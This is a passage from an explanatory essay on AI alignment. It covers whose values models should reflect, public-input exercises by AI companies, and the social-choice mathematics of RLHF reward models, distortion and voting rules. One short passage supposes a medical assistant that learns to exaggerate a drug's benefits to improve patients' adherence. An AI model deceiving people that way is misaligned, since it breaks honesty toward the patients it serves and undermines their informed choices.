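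- Overton pluralism: the system gives the range of reasonable answers. It might set out the case for living together, for paying a carer and for a nursing home. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate.)
- Steerable pluralism: the system answers from a perspective that somebody selects, such as a Confucian or a liberal one.
- Distributional pluralism: the system's answers match those of a population. If 60% of people favour living together, so do about 60 of every 100 answers.

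Matching a population's answers is useful for predicting a survey, but it seems a bad way to give advice, since a person who asks once gets an opinion picked at random. Offering a range of answers works much better for advice, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives a user may select. Sorensen and colleagues accept that such systems need limits, for example to exclude hateful replies, so the dispute about whose values should count becomes a dispute about who sets those limits.

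### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan would first set fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness for every system, whatever the local majority prefers. Beyond those standards, they think systems should adapt to people's language, customs and genuine differences in values, such as how much children owe their parents.

They argue that the values people actually hold often keep their societies corrupt or poor. In surveys of Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said it was common to get a job through personal connections. In a European survey, 68% agreed that bribery and connections were often the easiest way to get certain public services. An assistant that adapted to local practice would help people arrange these favours, and so help perpetuate them.

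Those figures record what people think happens, not what they want. Kazeev and Phan offer better evidence: fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said an official could never be justified in taking a bribe. They describe such attitudes as reasonable adaptations to bad institutions, so they don't want machines to learn them.

Of the four parts of the floor, competence is the goal, and the other three are constraints that the system may not break for any gain in competence. A medical assistant judged only by its patients' health might learn to exaggerate a drug's benefits, because patients who expect more from a drug are more likely to take it. The honesty constraint forbids this even when it would improve their health. Kazeev and Phan compromise on how strictly to enforce honesty, because people would abandon an assistant that lectured them about every sales pitch. Their assistant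 would write a sales pitch but wouldn't make up a satisfied customer to include in it.

They answer six objections, with uneven success. The commercial objection is that people like flattery, so an honest assistant will lose customers. They reply that companies already treat flattery as a defect, and that the harm it does may eventually change what people demand, which is more a hope than an argument. Another objection is that a fixed floor is undemocratic. They reply that majorities have often supported discrimination, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever raters a company's budget covered. The point about raters is strong, but it supports better sampling as much as it supports a floor.

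Some regulations require AI to respect "human-centred values", which Kazeev and Phan interpret as a demand for safety and accountability, not for a copy of public opinion. Another objection is that their argument relies too heavily on one theory of why societies fail, which blames institutions that let a small elite extract wealth. They answer that their argument depends only on bad values helping to keep a failing society as it is, whatever made it fail.

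Critics also say that the floor is a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defence comes from a tradition, but point out that each part of the floor has a test other than popularity. We can check a system's accuracy against the facts, its competence against results, its honesty against its own internal probabilities, and its lawfulness by whether it supports rules that apply predictably to everyone. They object to CEV because a machine following it would deceive people if humanity, on reflection, approved of well-meant deception. They present the floor as a set of means that people need for almost any goal, so nobody has to work out humanity's final goals first.

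This defence is convincing for bribery and flattery, but the floor excludes less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They give support for hitting children as an example of a widespread value that machines shouldn't adopt. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and note that the law allows parents to hit children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Suppose a parent in one of these places wants immediate obedience and asks how hard to smack. An assistant could report the evidence of harm and then answer, and its response would be accurate, honest and legal. It would arguably be competent too, since Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success. To refuse, the assistant needs a further principle, that a child's interests limit what a parent may do. Most readers will probably accept that principle,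 but it is the kind of moral claim that the floor was supposed to avoid.

The floor doesn't settle Rosa's case either, because her letters could be true and legal. Kazeev and Phan count "strategically incomplete" statements as dishonest. That standard might rule out sending each voter only what will alarm them, but most election leaflets would fail it too.

### Whether evolved values deserve trust

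Kazeev and Phan add that evolution shaped human values for survival in small groups, not for running large societies. Dale and Saad examine what would follow for AI, starting with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, the same is true of our values. Natural selection favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, so we have no good reason to trust them.

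If the argument applies to all values at once, it can't guide how we build AI, because any judgment about how to correct our values would be just as suspect and we would have nothing left to aim at. Dale and Saad consider narrower versions more plausible. For instance, philosophers have argued that evolution explains away our taste for revenge and our habit of ranking our own species above others. Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that moral facts depend on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have caused us to miss. Dale and Saad reply that evolution may have influenced our judgment about that theory too.

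The narrower arguments could justify ignoring preferences that come from hostility to outsiders, or including a group that people had left out. If humans exclude digital minds only because our ancestors never had to cooperate with any, that is no evidence that digital minds don't matter. But whoever decides which preferences to dismiss on evolutionary grounds would have great power over the result, and people see tribal instincts more easily in their opponents than in themselves.

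Dale and Saad worry more about a machine that comes across these arguments on its own and changes its values. They recommend building machines that err toward changing their values too little, because a safe machine could become dangerous by accepting an unsound argument but not by ignoring a sound one.

Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test this, researchers could show three versions of a model made-up evidence that we believe early death is bad only because of evolution. They would then ask the three to vote on killing one person in exchange for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would block the killing. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the parliament suits only situations where waiting is safe, which rules out driving on a motorway. Three versions of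 one model might also share the same mistakes, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

### Asking the public

AI companies have begun to ask people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a language model. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The researchers then turned the results into principles and trained a model on them, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

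The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, it also tended to answer contentious questions by recasting them in a positive light, where a model might otherwise refuse. This shows that developers can train a working model on principles from the public, though principles chosen by Americans may not suit people elsewhere. The exercise had only a small effect on Anthropic's own rules. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

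OpenAI has tried something similar with its Model Spec. Early pilots with about 1,000 people led to some changes, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise, also with about 1,000 people. They lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, but did not review the Spec itself.

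OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it sounds because, as OpenAI points out, the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, and its agreement with people may come partly from that data.

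Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarises the results. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It refused to allow more tailored political content, despite substantial support, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also favoured allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that change pending more research.

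The refusal is defensible. Participants judged one reply at a time, and a single tailored letter looks harmless, but Rosa's 20,000 letters don't, and neither do those of a thousand other campaigns. OpenAI acknowledges that its method didn't ask people to consider such effects. But it could have gone back and asked them, and it says it didn't check its final proposals with participants. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this work as helping to "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". So far the public has been closer to an adviser, since OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which suggestions to accept.

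The same participants had also rated criteria for what a good reply should do or avoid, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 requests. In one request, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants wanted the reply both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per request. For the manager's request, it keeps a legal warning and a challenge to the stereotype but drops the moral objection and the neutral tone.

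The researchers tested the criteria on 982 people, 297 of whom were new to the project. Individuals preferred the reply that better met the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The criteria matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons, so they are a better guide to the group's preferences than to a single member's. The project produced a public dataset and a way of scoring models. Outsiders could use these to see where a company's model departs from what people asked for, but the company is not obliged to change the model.

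### Those who can't answer a survey

Better sampling could include people who don't read English, but not people who haven't been born yet. Suppose a water authority asks an assistant whether to pump an aquifer dry to keep bills low. Every living customer might vote yes, but the people who will need the water in 2100 have no vote. If we counted future people equally, they could easily outnumber the living. If 80 billion people are born over the next few centuries, the 8 billion alive today would make up about 9% of the total.

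People not yet born will certainly need water, even though nobody knows what they will prefer. That is a reason to give their interests some weight directly instead of guessing how they would vote. The same approach works for animals. A hen can't rank four replies from a chatbot, but a farm's planning software can still count the hen's pain as a harm. Gabriel thinks moral principles can cover future people, animals and the natural environment in a way that preferences alone can't.

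Dale and Saad suggest that if our favouritism towards our own species is just a product of evolution, machines should perhaps respect animals and other AI systems whatever the majority prefers. Anyone who takes that view has to limit what a democratic public may decide and justify the limit to people who never agreed to it. The alternative is to let living people decide how much everyone else matters, as most laws on animals and the environment already do, but then a hen's pain counts only if enough voters care about it.

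## What is lost when many people's preferences become one score

Once developers have decided whose preferences to count, they have to combine those preferences. RLHF does this by giving each reply a single score, even when people disagree about it. Economists worked on the same problem long before RLHF. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow showed that any method of combining people's rankings that doesn't compare how much they care breaks at least one condition most people would want it to meet. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that, under different conditions, a society's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

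### Adding up utilities

Harsanyi's theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Society's utility must then have the form

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

apart from a constant. The weights are positive if society also prefers a lottery whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects.

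Suppose a council can give a grant to Anna's choir, to Ben's football club, or half to each. Anna's utility is 1 if the choir gets everything, ½ if it gets half and 0 if it gets nothing, and Ben feels the same about the club. Each of them is indifferent between splitting the grant and tossing a coin for all of it. Society must therefore be indifferent too, so the split is worth exactly the average of the two one-sided grants and can't be rated higher for being more equal. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so society's score can only be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

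The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this ignores fairness. If Anna and Ben have equal weights, giving Anna the whole grant is exactly as good as tossing a coin for it, but many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. Diamond concluded that society's preferences needn't satisfy independence, even if each person's do.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Since preferences alone don't make utilities comparable between people, somebody has to decide how a unit on Anna's scale compares with a unit on Ben's. AI researchers still often cite Harsanyi. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. Much RLHF research also evaluates methods by the average utility they deliver.

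### Combining rankings

Someone who doubts that we can compare Anna's utility with Ben's might use only their rankings. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any set of complete, transitive individual rankings into a complete, transitive ranking for society. If there are at least three options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone ranks A above B, so does society.
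- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how society ranks A against B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
- No dictator: no single person's strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting between pairs can fail to produce a group ranking, even when each person's preferences are consistent, because the majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three people rank three chatbot replies from best to worst. Ines ranks them A, B, C, Jonas ranks them B, C, A, and Kemi ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

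No set of scores can fit these majorities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a gap of about 0.69, so A should score 0.69 more than B, and B 0.69 more than C. A would then score 1.39 more than C, but C's majority over A requires A to score 0.69 less. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with the same majorities to show that a more detailed reward model can fit people's choices worse in one respect. A more detailed model distinguishes between more replies, so it may have to rank replies that form a cycle, which a coarser model avoids by treating them as the same. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the overall fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail.

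Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to Harsanyi's sum, which uses how strong preferences are, something rankings don't record. Designers who use only rankings have to choose which condition to give up. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares several rules that developers could build into training. The Copeland rule counts how many majority contests each reply wins, and the Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. If one reply beats every other by majority vote, both rules select it, but the usual Bradley–Terry method may not. All three satisfy unanimity and violate independence.

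### The voting rule inside a reward model

The usual method reproduces a voting rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Halpern and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks replies in the same order as their Borda scores if comparisons are unlimited and the model can give each reply any score.

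1. Training stops adjusting a reply's score when the average win rate that the model predicts for it, against randomly chosen candidates, equals its actual average win rate.
2. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of candidates.
3. So the replies with higher actual win rates get higher scores. A reply's average win rate is its Borda score on a different scale.

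Suppose 55% of people rank three replies A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate | Borda points per person | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to B, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, when only 45% do. B scores highest because of its wins against C. If the developers had never collected comparisons with C, A would have scored highest, even with everyone's opinions of A and B unchanged.

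Choosing B isn't obviously a mistake, since 45% of people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours replies that most people find acceptable, and critics complain that this rewards blandness. A bigger concern is that developers can easily switch rules without noticing. Many replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label before training, treating the minority's votes as noise. With those labels, the method follows Copeland's rule instead of Borda's, and A wins.

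### Near-duplicates and unanimous preferences

The result also depends on how many versions of each reply are in the data. Suppose the language model writes A in nine slightly different wordings, and people choose between those at random. Each version of A now has an average win rate of 51%, because it also wins half of its comparisons with the other eight versions. B's average falls to 50.5%, because it is compared with A nine times and with C only once. A now ranks above B only because it was repeated. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this problem is more serious for reward models than for elections.

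Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia and colleagues proposed, which gives less weight to replies in a crowded region of the space of possible replies, so that nine paraphrases count for about as much as one reply. It works if people's choices change only slightly when the wording does. Somebody still has to define when two replies are close, which is difficult because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a long answer.

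Even a preference that everyone shares can get lost. In practice a reward model can't give each reply whatever score it likes, because it has to score new replies using features it has learned. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the problem with a small case, which we can adapt as follows. A reward model scores replies by

d × detail + p × politeness,

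where the weights are limited by d² + p² = 1. The only person giving feedback cares twice as much about politeness as about detail, and compares three replies.

| Reply | Detail | Politeness | Person's utility | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | About 1 |
| Kind | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | About −0.01 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three comparisons involve the long reply, which differs greatly from the others in how much detail it gives. Predicting those two correctly and confidently improves the fit far more than correctly predicting the third, between the kind and plain replies, which differ only slightly. The model therefore puts nearly all its weight on detail and ranks the plain reply above the kind one, even though the only person it learned from preferred the kind one.

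When a model is fitted to several people's answers, their disagreements keep the weights limited without anyone having to impose a limit, because a large gap in either direction fits some of the answers badly. Ge and colleagues used this in 2024 to construct cases in which everyone prefers one reply but the fitted model scores another higher. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this failure remains possible with more flexible formulas and with small neural networks whose weights are bounded. They also show that, under certain assumptions, simple linear models avoid it if the differences between the compared replies cover all directions evenly and are all the same size.

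These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Large groups rarely agree about anything, so few unanimous preferences are at risk. The result matters more when the "voters" are written principles, which is how Hollender and Kraiczy apply it. A reply that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could then get the higher reward. Developers could reduce this risk by choosing their comparisons more carefully.

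### Why comparisons hide intensity

A comparison records which reply someone chose but not how much they cared. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, describe a population in which 70% of people prefer one option slightly, by one point, and 30% strongly prefer the other. If the minority's preference is worth 10 points, people lose 2.3 points on average when the majority's option wins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the majority choose their preferred option 73% of the time and people in the minority almost never choose it, so it wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score. It would still win 51% if the minority's preference were worth 1,000 points.

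A population in which everyone preferred that option by a twentieth of a point would produce the same 51%. That population would gain a little from the option, while the other would lose a lot, but nobody could distinguish the two using this kind of data, however much they collected.

Aouad and colleagues also find that, if the differences between replies follow a normal distribution, the fitted model is a weighted average of people's utilities that gives less weight to people with firmer preferences. A person's weight is p(1 − p), averaged over pairs of replies, where p is the chance that they choose the first reply. Someone who leans 60–40 on a typical pair gets roughly 24 times the weight of someone who leans 99–1.

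One proposal is to replace the usual measure of fit with a count of how many choices the model gets right. If individual tastes vary symmetrically around the average, this recovers the order of the average utilities. In a simulation with artificial users based on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. But it fails in the 70–30 example, where tastes aren't symmetric and 51% of choices still favour the wrong option.

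All of this assumes that people who choose more consistently care more. That assumption supplies the comparison between people that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, and it may be false. A careful reader and a distracted one might care equally about getting a good reply, but the model would treat the careful reader's preferences as stronger because that reader's choices would be more consistent.

### How much average utility a method can lose

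Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure the possible damage. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), each person's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1, and people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a parameter, β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the reply they like more. A method's distortion is the highest value, over all possible populations, of

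best achievable average utility / average utility the method delivers.

A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and 2 means that people could end up with half of what was possible. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible replies, however many people take part.

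| β | Chance of choosing the best possible reply over the worst | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices then carry less information about how strongly they prefer one reply to another. When people waver, the share who pick a reply rises with how much they like it. If they never waver, the data show only the order in which they rank the replies.

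To see where the figure of 2.5 comes from, suppose β is 5 and about 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special reply and 0 from any other. The remaining 80% get 0 from the special reply and 0.1 from any other. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so with hundreds of replies, a method has almost no chance of finding the special one. It will deliver an average utility of about 0.08, when 0.20 was possible. Weakening the majority's preference further raises the ratio to 2.53.

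If each person makes several comparisons, a method could use them to find people who keep choosing the same reply. The bound still applies to any method that almost never picks a reply that loses every majority contest, and most respectable voting rules meet this condition. The special reply could narrowly lose every contest and still have by far the highest average utility.

The last column of the table applies to RLHF when nothing restrains the model from moving away from its original behaviour. Gölz and colleagues also compare it with Nash learning from human feedback, which predicts how often people would prefer one reply to another instead of giving each reply a single score. This method trains the language model against a rival until no rival could write replies that people prefer to the model's more than half the time. For Ines, Jonas and Kemi, the trained model would give each of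 the three replies a third of the time. The method's distortion equals the lowest value any method can guarantee. The proof uses the fact that people would prefer even the ideal model's replies in no more than half of comparisons, which limits how much more average utility the ideal model could deliver.

That is a strong worst-case guarantee, but Nash learning isn't always the better choice. In the 70–30 example, it would also pick the option that wins 51% of the time.

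RLHF's guarantee gets much worse when training includes the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose again that β is 5, and that 97% of people get a utility of 1 from reply C, 0.2 from A and 0 from B. The other 3% get 1 from B and 0 from the others. The original model hardly ever writes C, and the penalty prevents it from learning to, so the choice is between A and B. But 99% of the replies people compared were C, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B does so in 3.6% of comparisons and A in 3.2%, so B gets the higher score. The model learns to write B, which gives people an average utility of 0.03, when A would have given them 0.19. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β.

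They add that public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank language models with the same fitting method. The top-ranked model may therefore be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one, especially since Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

### RLHF under better conditions

The example with reply C depends on people comparing replies that the model would hardly ever write. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch and not from RLHF itself. Their analysis limits how extreme the fitted scores can be. With that limit, if people compare replies drawn from the original model, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor. If the replies come from a different source, the distortion in a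 typical case also grows with B, an upper limit on the logarithm of how much more common a reply is in one source than in the other. A plain-language summary of the paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This is a good defence of RLHF as a way to raise average utility, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of their own model's replies. Developers who reuse comparisons of other models' replies may be further from meeting the proof's conditions. But RLHF still has the loss that every method faces, and a high average can leave some groups badly served.

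### Comparing the remedies

In the earlier example, 55% of people rank the replies A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. This example shows what information different remedies need. Here are two populations with those rankings.

| Population | Utilities for the 55% (A, B, C) | Utilities for the 45% (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 |
| Keen majority | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 |

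If everyone always chooses the reply they prefer, the two populations produce identical comparisons. The methods below deliver these average utilities.

| Method | What people get | Mild majority | Keen majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | B | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Nash learning | A | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| A random person's favourite | A 55% of the time, B 45% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| The single reply that is best for the worse-off group | B, then A | 0.89 | 0.91 |
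| Each group's own favourite | A for the 55%, B for the 45% | 1 | 1 |

RLHF and Nash learning each do well in one population and badly in the other, and developers can't tell from comparisons alone which population they have.

**Asking each person more than once** can help. A single question gets a 50–50 response both from a population that is indifferent between two kinds of reply and from one that is evenly split between people with strong opposing preferences. If researchers ask each person about two similar pairs, indifferent people will choose the same kind of reply both times about half the time, while people with strong preferences nearly always will. In the example with the special reply, about 31% of people would choose it in both comparisons, against 25% for any other reply. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to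 work out the whole mix of preferences in a population. How long people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Recording who gave which answer seems the easiest improvement for developers to make, since many raters already rate more than one reply. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that even a little information about users helps, and that feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best policy. But it also finds that methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model, need an impractical amount of data to learn that policy.

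Picking a person at random and following their preference protects minorities without measuring how strongly anyone feels. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, RLHF and Nash learning would both give everyone the majority's choice every time. Random selection would give the minority its choice 49% of the time. It also gives people no reason to lie about what they prefer, whereas a method that counts strength of feeling rewards anyone who exaggerates.

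Comparisons from anonymous people don't always reveal their favourites. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half ranks B, A, C and half ranks C, A, B, but the favourites are then B and C instead of A and C. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which shares of favourites would fit the data, and aim for a policy that chooses each option roughly in proportion to its share. Choosing randomly like this ignores compromises. If everyone in the first population valued their favourite at 1, B at 0.9 and their last choice at 0, following a random person's favourite would give an average of 0.5, while choosing B would give everyone 0.9.

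**Egalitarian objectives** favour compromises more directly. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's utilities together favours the first reply, as does judging each reply by its value to the worst-off. Adopting such a rule means rejecting one of Harsanyi's conditions, and Diamond's example gives some reason to do so. These rules also require richer data than single comparisons, because they depend on how much people care.

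**Serving groups differently** can work better than any single answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes account of the groups a user belongs to, such as an age group or people with technical training. The groups can overlap, and each person needs to make only one comparison. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives to the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite that the model is free to give them, that group's distortion approaches 1.

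Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They measured the distortion for the worst-served of six groups by comparing what that group got with the best fixed mix of coffees for it.

| Method | Coffee ratings | Answers to "Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific policy | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
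| Choosing at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The group-specific policy served the worst-off group best in both tests. With coffee, though, serving the four coffees at random did almost as well, because they differed much less in quality than the answers about the sky, two of which were wrong. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgment, after looking at a separate sample of the ratings. A language model playing different characters rated the answers about the sky, so that test is weaker evidence about people. Brodkey and colleagues didn't include RLHF in the comparison. Both tests also treat one rater's 4 as equal to another's.

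### Choices that people have to share

A natural extension of group-specific policies is a separate reward model for each user, which would seem to make combining preferences unnecessary. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a person's tastes from a handful of comparisons by assuming that those tastes are a mixture of a few common patterns. They also warn that such systems could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

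Personalising works when a reply affects only the person who receives it. If A and B are two ways of explaining why the sky is blue, 55% of people can have A and 45% can have B. But a hospital with two rules for deciding which patient gets a kidney can't follow both for the same kidney. A personalised assistant would learn that Rosa, the council candidate, wants to send 20,000 letters that play on voters' fears. The voters might have their own assistants, but those can't stop hers from writing the letters. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that once a system's decisions affect more than one person, designers have to choose how to reconcile people's preferences.

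Wojtowicz and colleagues propose describing a system by how much each person gains or loses from it, compared with making every decision at random. If people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, designers can then look for the system with the highest total gain that leaves no person or group worse off by more than a fixed amount. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is a special case. The researchers apply these rules to people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot replies and trolley problems.

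A limit on harm would help in the example of the two populations. If no group may fall below 0.5, the limit rules out A when the majority's preference is mild and B when it is strong. But designers can apply the limit only if they know how much each group stands to lose, and somebody has to choose the 0.5 for people who would set different limits.
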